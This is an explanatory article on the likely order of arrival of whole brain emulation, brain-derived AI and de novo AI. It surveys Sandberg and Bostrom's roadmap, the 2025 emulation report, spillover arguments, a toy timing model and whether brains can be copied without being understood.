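# The order in which brain emulation, narrow AI and general AI are developed

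## What is brain emulation, and in what orders could it and AI arrive?

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Emulation is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a working copy of a human brain would itself be a machine with human abilities, and because the neuroscience needed to make one might help engineers build other kinds of intelligent machines. Since about 2008, a fairly small group of researchers has debated whether emulation or other AI would arrive first, and whether the order affects the risk of a catastrophe.

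### Copying a brain

Brains work through neurons, cells that receive and send electrical signals. Neurons pass signals to each other at small junctions called synapses, usually by one cell releasing a chemical that acts on the next. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them, and connectomics is the making of such maps. Brains learn and remember through plasticity, which means changes in neurons and their connections. Synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and connections form or disappear. A brain model without plasticity might reproduce a moment of someone's mental life, but it could not learn a new job.

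*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three capabilities. The first is recording a living brain's activity, with electrodes or with microscopes that detect fluorescent signals from active cells. The second is mapping the brain's structure after death. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces the neurons from image to image, and people correct its mistakes. The third is building and running a model of the brain. Modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the map, adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings, and give the model a simulated or robotic body. To check the model, they also need recordings that they did not use to fit it.

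*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the field's founding document, had a slightly different list: scanning, translating the scan into a model, and simulation. It left open how much of a neuron's behaviour could be deduced from a scan of its structure. The 2025 list includes recording as a separate item, because wiring alone does not reveal how often neurons fire or how strongly they respond to each other. This arguably makes emulation depend more on learning how neurons work, and so gives AI developers more findings to use before emulation is achieved.

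A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, including some 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. It has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a mouse brain has about 70 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging one human brain at the resolution connectomics needs would produce at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of data. Because other writers use the phrase "whole brain" loosely, they apply it only to models that include at least 90% of the original's neurons, or roughly 77 billion for a human.

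### Emulation and simulation

A computer model can match a brain's behaviour without working like a brain. Both the 2008 and the 2025 reports call such a model a simulation, and keep the word emulation for a model that gives the same outputs because it reproduces the internal causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that takes in the inputs I, and which yields outputs O by a rule g:

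x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if its state also changes by the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain probably can't meet either definition strictly, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Anything the model does is then something the original brain might have done.

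Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

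In practice, whether a model counts as an emulation is a matter of degree. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the 2025 report, sets a working standard for a faithful emulation, which no existing model meets. It requires a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, many cell types, detailed models of each neuron's separate compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems, timing to the millisecond and a virtual body.

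Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish grades of success. An emulation could show the full range of behaviour typical of its species, keep most of the memories and skills of a particular individual, or fill a social role, such as doing somebody's job. They list separately, and mostly don't discuss, whether the copy would be conscious or would be the same person. The ability to do a job matters most for the question of order, because an emulation that could do a scientist's work would change the world in much the same way whether or not philosophers agreed about its identity.

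### The kinds of AI in the comparison

Narrow AI performs one task or a limited range of tasks. An example from brain research is software that traces neurons through stacks of microscope images.

General AI can do most of the intellectual work that a person can do. Experts disagree about what exactly would qualify, as *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) notes, and this affects any claim about order because a looser standard gives an earlier date. A faithful emulation of a working engineer would meet any reasonable standard, so *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman, 2012) treats emulation as one possible route to general AI rather than a rival to it. "Emulation comes first" therefore means that it comes before any *other* form of general AI.

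In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) describes two routes besides emulation. De novo AI is engineered without copying the brain's specific mechanisms. Today's large language models are an example. Schons describes them as prediction engines whose "neural networks" have very little in common with brain tissue. Brain-derived AI, often called neuromorphic in the literature, uses the brain's algorithms without copying a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined one such system, in which engineers run the cortex's circuitry and learning rules as a general-purpose learner.

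The border between these two is not sharp. Artificial neural networks descend from simplified models of real neurons. If that ancestry is enough, brain-derived AI is everywhere, but much less AI qualifies if the definition requires a specific mechanism taken from a specific part of the brain. Eth also notes that a copy of a generic human brain falls between brain-derived AI and the emulation of a particular person.

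A partial brain emulation reproduces only some useful part or aspect of a brain. In 2020 the Allen Institute for Brain Science published a model of a column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons in biological detail and 179,000 simpler ones around them. The modellers showed it moving patterns and compared its responses with recordings from live mice, and independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. The model falls short of Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, which requires data scanned from one actual brain, because the Allen Institute inferred its connections from many sources. A broader definition also includes methods and findings, and is more useful here because AI developers can use a finding long before there is any working model.

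Zanichelli and colleagues also describe another model of the same region of mouse brain that is much closer to simulation. Its developers trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex to predict what each neuron would do, without using a wiring map. It predicts well, even for videos that were not in its training data. Brain data can evidently produce a capable program that is not much of an emulation.

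### The possible orders

With these terms there are four orders that the literature takes seriously:

- Brain emulation arrives before any other form of general AI. This is the emulation-first ordering. Emulated people would then be on hand if and when somebody built a more powerful AI of another kind.
- Brain-derived AI arrives before emulation, as a by-product of the work on emulation. Researchers learn enough about the brain to build something intelligent before they learn enough to copy anyone.
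- De novo AI arrives before emulation, out of computing and machine learning, and owes little or nothing to emulation research.
- Narrow AI tools arrive first and make emulation feasible, emulation follows, and general AI of other kinds comes last.

Real events could be less tidy than this. Emulation might come in stages, with crude copies well before good ones, and a crude copy might not be the person scanned, or even a sane mind. AI tools could also improve gradually until they were general AI, in which case the last order on the list would become the one above it. Schons wrote in October 2025 that language models had surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks. At that time, brain models covered the whole brain only in animals such as worms, larval fish and flies. De novo AI is plainly ahead, but this doesn't show whether those who expected AI to come first were right about the reason.

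### Where the question came from

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop in May 2007 that led to the 2008 roadmap. The workshop avoided social consequences, and the roadmap is mostly about microscopes, image processing and computing power. However, one short passage raises most of the points disputed later. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation should not require a high-level understanding of the brain (a claim discussed in its own section below), but that such understanding, if anyone reached it, could probably produce AI. They add that powerful AI would remove some of the reasons for emulating brains but could also greatly speed up neuroscience and so help emulation. Success in parts of the emulation project could also help AI.

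Strategists soon took this up. At the Singularity Summit of 2009, a conference on the future of AI, Sandberg presented the roadmap and Anna Salamon spoke about a possible explosion in machine intelligence, according to Razib Khan's review of the talks. Salamon mentions in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* an informal poll of workshop participants at that summit, in which the vast majority thought emulation would offer a safer route to general AI. The participants were hardly a neutral sample, but their view explains why people began to ask whether they could make emulation arrive sooner.

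Salamon put that question to a 2011 conference on general AI in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Both then worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and released the recording (MIRI, 2014). Salamon named three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the modelling of neural systems on computers. All three also speed up brain-like AI. Anyone who funded them to get emulation first would have to know whether they would speed up emulation or brain-like AI more, and Salamon said she was least certain about this part of the argument. She also raised the possibility that a limited and partly controlled AI might build the emulations, which would then build more sophisticated AI.

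In *Will the emulations save us from the robots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant separated the claim that a high-fidelity emulation would be a great gain if it fell into our laps from the claim that pushing the technology forward would make us safer. People tended to run the two together, but many who accepted the first rejected the second. Analysis of the matter was still thin. An estimate in the discussion put the two main institutes' work on it at some person-months, but not person-years.

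In 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much larger audience, but emulation was still a minority interest among people who built AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, cites a survey on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. Among participants at conferences on general AI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, compared with none in a group drawn from the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

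### Two readings of "narrow AI first"

The forecast that narrow AI will come before brain emulation can mean two different things, and both meanings come from that passage in the roadmap.

On one reading, narrow AI is a by-product of emulation research. A laboratory sets out to copy a brain, works out how some part of it does something useful, and somebody turns the finding into software long before the copy is ready. Bostrom made this forecast in 2014, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, where he expected emulation efforts to "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they achieved even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same expectation to argue against the research, reasoning that a project is far more likely to solve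 some of the problems than nearly all of them. The by-product might not stay narrow. A model of the visual cortex might give us a better image recogniser, but a learning rule that served the whole cortex could conceivably give us general AI, which Eth regards as a particularly unfortunate outcome for emulation research. The next two sections examine the reasons to expect such spillover and whether one can copy a brain without understanding it.

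On the other reading, narrow AI comes first because emulation needs it as a tool. Engineers develop it for their own purposes, and brain researchers then use it to trace neurons, compress images or fit models, until emulation becomes practical. This reading is tested in the sections on how close human emulation is and on whether AI could build it. The section on what brain research and AI have given each other compares both readings with the historical record.

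Both readings could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a brain-mapping laboratory adopts image-recognition software that an internet company wrote to sort photographs, for example, narrow AI has come before emulation, as forecast, but emulation research did not produce it. If the by-product reading is correct, money spent on emulation may hasten general AI, including kinds that nobody knows how to make safe. The tool reading gives no such reason to worry about emulation research. It implies instead that progress in AI will bring emulation closer, whether or not anybody intends it.

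## Why might work on brain emulation produce other kinds of AI first?

To copy a whole brain, researchers have to solve every part of the problem. An engineer who only wants a useful machine may be able to stop much earlier. The expectation that emulation research will spill over into other AI rests on this difference. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain emulation needs many components, such as a wiring map, models of the various cell types and rules for plasticity.
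2. Researchers will solve these components at different times.
3. Some incomplete set of them is enough for a useful AI system, perhaps with ordinary engineering in place of whatever is missing.
4. Somebody who can get hold of that set will want to use it.
5. Therefore useful AI drawn from emulation research will appear before the first whole brain emulation.

Few people would dispute that brain emulation requires many components. Zanichelli and colleagues expect even a minimal emulation to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent the different cell types, model each neuron at least as a single point, and run on the timescale of individual electrical pulses. The list omits plasticity, so an emulation that could learn would need more. The components are unlikely to arrive together, since microscopes, tissue chemistry and neuron models come from different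 specialists with different budgets. The main disagreements are over whether an incomplete set would be useful and whether others could adopt it.

### From shared inputs to coupled technologies

Salamon makes the simplest argument, that the three inputs to emulation also speed up brain-like AI. She thought computer hardware was hard for a funder to influence and that brain imaging could be automated, which left computational neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck and the natural place to put more money. Unfortunately, computational neuroscience is probably also the input that would most help builders of brain-like AI, because it deals with how neural systems compute.

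Shared inputs bring both technologies closer, so expecting brain-like AI first requires a reason to think it needs less of them. Bostrom gave one in his 2014 article for The Conversation. He wrote that a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off, but that programmers might pick up enough of its basic computational principles to adapt them for computers without worrying much about the biological details. Some principles were already known, such as that the brain is a neural network, learns partly from reward, and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Perhaps only a few more remained to be found. Bostrom therefore expected neuromorphic AI to come before even a crude emulation.

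In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of link technology coupling, meaning that an attempt to develop one technology tends to bring about another. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book's fourteenth chapter, says that if we try to build brain emulations we may get neuromorphic AI, and that this is probably bad. A funder therefore has to judge emulation and neuromorphic AI together. How early neuromorphic AI arrives depends on how many principles are still missing, and Bostrom's "perhaps a few" is a guess. If there are dozens, and they interact, neuromorphic AI might come only slightly before emulation.

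A stronger version appears in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), an essay on whether brain mapping makes catastrophe from AI more or less likely. Byrnes thinks that people working towards emulation would necessarily learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms to build brain-like general AI, and that somebody would presumably build it before the emulation was ready. (Whether copying really requires such understanding is the subject of the next section.) What is most useful here is a list of reasons why emulation might take years longer even if a complete human connectome were already sitting on a hard drive:

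- The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them. An emulator would then have to translate a person's existing memories into a new format, possibly with losses.
- Someone building brain-like AI can put artificial components wherever the biology is still obscure.
- Emulation may need data that a connectome leaves out, for instance on which genes are active in each cell.
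- An adult brain has spent decades adjusting to one particular body, and may cope badly with a different one.

None of these would delay a developer who only wanted a machine that learns as the brain does. I think this supports the argument better than only observing that brains are complicated, because it identifies work that someone building an emulation has to do and an AI developer can skip.

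The fullest version of this argument is the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay that calls emulation research harmful by default. It counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial brain emulation. Its case rests mostly on how much harder some parts of the problem are than others. Brains range from small to huge, and some regions lie near the surface, where instruments can reach them. Electrical signals last milliseconds, while changes in gene activity or in a neuron's shape take hours or days. Some cell types are rare, and every scanning method compromises on coverage, resolution, speed or cost. Different areas of research therefore advance at different rates, and even a well-funded push would leave some parts of the brain out of reach for a long time.

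The essay concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would do harm, and that only near-complete success would do good. With partial success, AI developers would take what they could use before there was an emulated human who might have made the world safer. Nobody has a list of the problems to count, so the percentages are not measurements. The essay also defines emulation research as work that helps to reproduce the brain structures responsible for human intelligence. Under that definition, successful research is bound to produce something of interest to AI developers, and a project that merely collected brain images might not qualify as emulation research.

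### An illustration with ten components

A toy calculation shows what must be true for the argument to hold. The numbers are invented and are not a forecast. Suppose an emulation has ten components, and researchers solve each one independently after a random time that follows an exponential distribution with an average of one unit. The chance of solving a component in the next month is then the same however long people have already worked on it.

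While all ten are unsolved, the first solution takes 1/10 of a unit on average, because any of the ten will do. The next takes 1/9 and the one after that 1/8. In general, the expected wait for k components is

E(k) = 1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1/(11 − k)

If any three of the ten components make a useful system, that system arrives after 0.34 units of time on average. All ten take 2.93 units, almost nine times as long. A project that lost its funding after one unit would have at least three components with a probability of about 99%, and all ten with a probability of about 1%.

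The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Assumption | Wait for a useful system | Wait for all ten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three components are enough | 0.34 | 2.93 | 2.59 |
| Only one particular set of three will do | 1.83 | 2.93 | 1.10 |
| Any nine are enough | 1.93 | 2.93 | 1.00 |
| Only one particular set of nine will do | 2.83 | 2.93 | 0.10 |
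| Any three are enough, but one component takes ten times as long on average | 0.37 | 10.42 | 10.05 |
| Any three are enough, and half of each component's chance of solution comes from a breakthrough that settles all ten | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.27 |
| The same, with nine-tenths of the chance from the shared breakthrough | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.14 |

A single very hard component greatly lengthens the time between a useful system and the full emulation, which supports the essay's emphasis on uneven difficulty. That gap is short if a useful system needs nearly every component or if the solutions tend to arrive together, and it would disappear if they always did. The essay considers an extreme case, a scanner that produces no brain data for the first 95% of the research and then all of it at once, and dismisses it as very unlikely. That seems right for emulation as a whole, but a milder version could occur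 if, for example, many neuron models were held up for lack of the same kind of recording.

The 5%-to-95% claim therefore assumes that a small and fairly arbitrary selection of components is valuable. In the example where any nine are needed, a project that had solved half the problems would not yet have helped AI developers.

### Is part of a brain any use?

A common objection is that knowing how neurons work doesn't give you a mind, just as knowing how transistors work doesn't give you AI. Someone could describe perfectly how a transistor switches and have no idea how to write a chess program, because the program lies in how millions of transistors are arranged and what they are set to do. By the same reasoning, a perfect model of a neuron would help biologists but not an AI company.

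The objection is quite strong for single neurons. It's weaker for larger pieces of the brain, because neuroscientists, unlike an inventor with a box of transistors, have a complete working system to study. This gives them evidence that each circuit they examine is part of something that works. As Bostrom points out, the human brain is an example of a generally intelligent system, and researchers can try to work out how it produces that intelligence.

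Having a working design does not guarantee understanding it. One reader replied to the essay that developers can already inspect every internal value in a language model, and that this has brought them little closer to a theory of intelligence. A brain is far harder to inspect. Byrnes argues that a connectome of the cortex mainly records the equivalent of a trained model's parameters, the settings left by a lifetime of learning, and gives only indirect information about the procedure that produced them. Researchers also already have a vast literature on the cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so Byrnes expects further advances in mapping to help only slightly in working out the cortex's learning algorithm. On this view, a project could complete one of the most expensive components of an emulation and give AI developers fairly little help.

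A developer could also use brain tissue without understanding how it works, by taking a working model of a piece of cortex, enlarging it, and training it as one part of an ordinary AI system. The essay presents this as a greater danger than any flash of insight, and notes that emulation projects may pioneer the technique. Where they lack data about some mechanism, they will be tempted to put in a generic learning component and train it until the whole model performs well. This training rewards whatever works, whether or not a human brain does it that way. The result could resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become more alien as its artificial parts did more of the learning. It would be a poor emulation but possibly a capable AI, and its makers would have shown others how to build one.

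Some supporters of emulation have suggested leaving out plasticity, on the grounds that fast electrical signals do most of the brain's moment-to-moment computing and that the slower changes contain the dangerous secrets. The essay replies that a person who can't form new memories or concepts isn't worth much as a worker, and that a one-minute human would be about as useful as a language model, which we already have. This suggests that an emulation without plasticity would fail to deliver the benefits people want, but also that a good deal of progress towards emulation could be made before AI developers found anything worth taking.

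*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more sceptical. It argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, even after distillation, in which a developer trains a leaner program to imitate the original. If a whole emulated brain can't compete, a fragment of one presumably can't either. But spillover could still occur, because a developer could take a single idea from the fragment, such as a way to learn from fewer examples, and use it in a purpose-built system.

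The early benefits might also have little to do with AI. A comment on *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience needed for emulation could be useful long before anyone is emulated, for example by enabling fast connections between brains and computers. This supports the general idea that parts of emulation research can be useful before the whole is finished, but not the prediction that they will be used for AI.

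### Narrow or general by-products

Whether a by-product of emulation research would stay narrow depends on which part of the brain gives up its secrets first.

Byrnes divides the brain roughly in two. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, which acquire their abilities from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which help to control hunger and other basic drives, contain hundreds of circuits with specific jobs. This is Byrnes's own theory, and other neuroscientists would draw the lines differently. If it's roughly right, a finding about a hunger circuit would apply only to hunger, but the learning procedure of one patch of cortex might work across nearly all of the cortex, which is fairly uniform. A developer who discovered that procedure would have a general learner from the start, so there might be no long period of narrow tools to serve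 as a warning.

Byrnes also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms already focus on the brain's learning systems. If he is right, general AI is more likely to arrive early as a by-product of emulation work, but ordinary neuroscience might also lead to it without an emulation project.

Emulations of animal brains, which researchers plan to make first, raise the same question. Another reader of the essay argued that projects would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would not reach superhuman intelligence however long it ran. The essay's author replied that the danger was that others might multiply its cortex many times over and train the enlarged version. The argument would be stronger for a small monkey, and stronger still for a chimpanzee. Nobody knows whether enlarging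 a mouse cortex this way would make it much more intelligent, and there is no emulated mouse cortex on which to test the idea.

### Who would take it up?

Investors are funding AI based on the brain. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a company that is setting up a neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, small structures in the cortex thought to be important for processing information. Flourish wants to use the findings to build AI that needs far less power than language models. It estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that consumption more than tenfold. Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and in the nearer term it plans a continuously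 learning model for consumer devices.

*Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute, a research funder, plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on a programme led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. The programme will study how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. The essay names Astera as a group that would be quick to use cheaper or more accurate ways of working out the brain's algorithms.

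This is good evidence of demand but not yet of spillover, because Flourish is paying for its own brain research and hasn't yet shown that the research makes better AI. (A section below covers how much AI has taken from neuroscience. The essay argues that it has taken little so far because neuroscience hasn't got far enough to offer much.) Well-funded companies like Flourish also make an emulation project less important as a source of leaks. If Flourish found the cortex's learning algorithm on its own, emulators would have little left to give away, and the essay concedes that a race to emulation might then be worth trying.

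Some readers of the essay argued that spillover from emulation research hardly matters, because AI companies are already improving their systems quickly without any help from brain research. The author replied that people who hope emulations will protect us from dangerous AI must believe that a human mind in a computer could do something important that existing AI can't. If it could, a project nearing success would have put that ability, or much of it, into a computer before the emulation was finished, and AI developers could use it. If it couldn't, spillover would be harmless, but emulations would also do little to protect us.

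The dilemma is a good one, but it has a gap. People might want emulations mainly because their familiar motives would make them trustworthy, and emulations could then be worth having even if they were no cleverer than the AI around them. An AI company would be much less tempted to copy that trustworthiness than a better learning algorithm. Still, every advance in de novo AI reduces what spillover from emulation research could add.

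### Could one secret project keep its findings?

A single closed project might prevent others from using its partial results by publishing nothing until the emulation was running. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if the project were giant and perfectly secret, and had unlimited time before any other form of general AI arrived. These conditions would be very hard to meet, and progress in de novo AI has made unlimited time look especially unrealistic.

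Secrecy would also be hard for practical reasons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a few hundred people worldwide work on brain emulation, spread across academic laboratories, and says that success would require a concerted effort to industrialise the whole pipeline of neuroscience. A secret project would have to hire many of these people and a great many engineers, and keep them quiet for years. Colleagues would notice if much of a small field stopped publishing. Staff who left would take their skills with them, and even a rumour that some method worked would give competitors an idea of where to look.

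A project might instead try to avoid learning anything that could leak. It would scan a brain in enormous detail, run the copy without analysing it, and shut down if the copy failed. This plan would at least be coherent if the scanner recorded every atom and a computer could simulate them all. A real project would need to save effort, so it would test its methods on small pieces of brain, build partial models and look for details it could leave out. Its equipment could also copy a piece of cortex just as well as a whole brain.

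Secrecy also does not stop a project's own members from selling a valuable partial emulation, and they would have strong reason to do so if the project were late and short of money.

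## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Researchers who copied a brain without learning how it works would have no theory of intelligence to leak, so AI developers might get little from the project before the emulation ran. But if researchers have to work out the brain's algorithms before they can copy it, AI developers could use those algorithms while the emulation was unfinished. The by-product version of the narrow-first ordering therefore depends a good deal on how much researchers must understand about the brain to copy it.

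In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes describes two kinds of program that brain emulation might produce. A pure copy would be an enormous list of neurons, giving each one's properties, the neurons it connects to and the types of synapse that connect them. A reverse-engineered emulation would look more like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables. Only the person's memories and habits would still be stored as illegible tables of numbers.

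Nobody could do much with the pure copy except run it, since random changes would mostly break it. With the readable version, somebody could make the cortex ten times larger, or replace the person's innate drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. Byrnes would much prefer the pure copy for safety reasons, but doesn't believe there is a workable way to make one.

### The case for copying

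Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in 2008 that emulation requires only a database of low-level facts about a brain and the local rules that change its state from moment to moment. They separate knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose the brain combines the parts of a concept through rhythmic firing. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of them will produce it, even if the modellers do not know what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term non-organicism for the assumption that emulation does not require knowing why the brain is organised as it is.

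Anyone can copy and run ordinary software, such as a program that factors large numbers, without knowing the method it uses, because engineers know exactly how a processor carries out each instruction. Neuroscientists don't yet understand neurons that well.

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to think a brain could be copied without being understood as a whole. The brain evolved to process signals robustly, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from the cell's other processes. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this basis. Once we understand how each type of cell transforms its signals, we can emulate the cells one by one, and the brain's signal processing is the sum of theirs. The comparison with artificial ears is helpful but limited, because an artificial ear sends its signals to a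 living brain that can adapt to the device's faults. An emulation would have no living brain to do this.

The argument also requires the brain to have a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Physicists can predict the large-scale behaviour of a laser without following each atom, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small disturbances grow into large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some convenient scale, modellers can ignore everything smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

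### Levels of detail and their price

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, from abstract modules of the mind at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

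To estimate the computing power for each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things a model tracks by the operations in each update and the updates per second. For level 6 this gives

10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations per second.

The table gives their estimates for emulating a human brain in real time. The dates are their 2008 projections of when a million dollars would buy a computer capable of this. The earlier year is based on trends in supercomputers and the later one on trends in ordinary machines.

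| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

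Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computation required by ten million, though both levels are within the range that most participants thought plausible. Later estimates still depend on the level of detail chosen. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a model that divides each neuron into five compartments, before any reduction from clever programming.

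A more detailed brain model can require less theory. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that basic mechanics is well understood, whereas the functions of whole brain areas are probably very complicated. A modeller who tracked every molecule would need little theory of how the mind works, but would need the positions of some 10²⁵ molecules and a computer far beyond anything available. The claim that a brain can be copied without being understood is therefore easiest to defend at levels of detail that are not feasible, while at levels 4 to 6 modellers have to know what they can safely leave out.

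*Everything and More*, an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, seems to argue the opposite, that the lower the relevant level, the more we would need to know. The two claims are compatible if the first is about theory and the second mainly about data. Either way, emulation is somewhat less appealing as a short cut.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulators still need theories to recognise relevant data, and some grasp of higher-level phenomena to test their simulations. The dispute is about how much understanding this involves and whether it is the kind AI developers want.

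### Testing a copy

Randal Koene, the neuroengineer who coined the term whole brain emulation, used to put more emphasis on copying. In a later interview on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, he called that view a bit naive. It assumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted it correctly into model settings, and chosen the right kind of model, all of which need testing. Before researchers could check whether a model of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, matched a particular person's, they would need a fairly good idea of how human hippocampi work. Koene still thinks researchers could copy an individual without understanding everything about that person, but that they would need to know a great deal about brains in general.

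One possible reply is to test what the copy does. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommends many tests, from the timing of electrical pulses to mazes, language tasks and questions about personal memories. Emulators could compare the copy's scores with the original person's without a theory of intelligence. But they could not tell from a bad score which of their many assumptions was wrong, and Linssen and Koene think even a comprehensive set of tests would not be enough to establish that a copy is faithful. I think Koene's argument is strongest as a point about repairs, because people who don't understand a copy can recognise that it is faulty but will struggle to fix it.

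### Two examples from Byrnes

Byrnes's first example is the release of the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding. While an infant suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. Researchers knew about the pulses but couldn't explain how the cells synchronized their firing, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. The explanation took about another twenty years. In a 2008 computer model by Gareth Leng's group, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks usually treat as inputs. These chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue to nearby cells.

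A model based only on the wiring map would have had nothing to synchronise these cells. The researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, and the neurons were unusually easy to reach, but somebody copying an unfamiliar circuit might not know that a behaviour was missing. An engineer who wanted only the function could write a short program that released a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

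In the second example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food may avoid it from then on. According to Byrnes, this doesn't happen if the sickness follows within minutes or comes days later. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found two molecular processes in the insular cortex that could link the taste to the later sickness. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight.

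Suppose a laboratory assumes that only the last few seconds of input affect such a neuron's behaviour. Its data will make no sense, because the same input will produce different results depending on what the animal tasted that morning. An emulated scientist could function without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes help people return to an idea they were thinking about a few hours earlier.

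Byrnes also questions whether copying a brain involves fewer puzzles than understanding it. Copying seems attractive if brains are made from a few standard parts arranged in many ways, but some parts are unusual. The thalamus, for example, contains junctions where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. If there are many such oddities, there could be as many types of part to study as there are functions to understand. Byrnes estimates that there are no more than a few thousand functions, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes with which to specify the brain's design and build the rest of the body. This is a rough argument, and nobody has counted the parts or the functions.

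A small circuit in the lobster's stomach shows how long it can take to understand even a few dozen neurons, and suggests that a detailed model can still be incomplete. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned it in 2008 as one of the few networks whose models were not much simpler than the real thing. But according to *The Idea of the Brain*, a book that Byrnes quotes without having checked the passage, decades of work on the circuit still haven't fully explained what it does.

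### What a wiring map leaves out

Besides gene activity, a connectome omits the many neuropeptides (small proteins that carry signals between cells) and most functions of glia (brain cells other than neurons). Some glia influence the daily rhythm of activity. *Everything and More* adds hormones and neuromodulators to the list. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as serotonin and dopamine, that can change how whole circuits respond. Drugs can make a person sleepy or excited within minutes, probably without altering the wiring.

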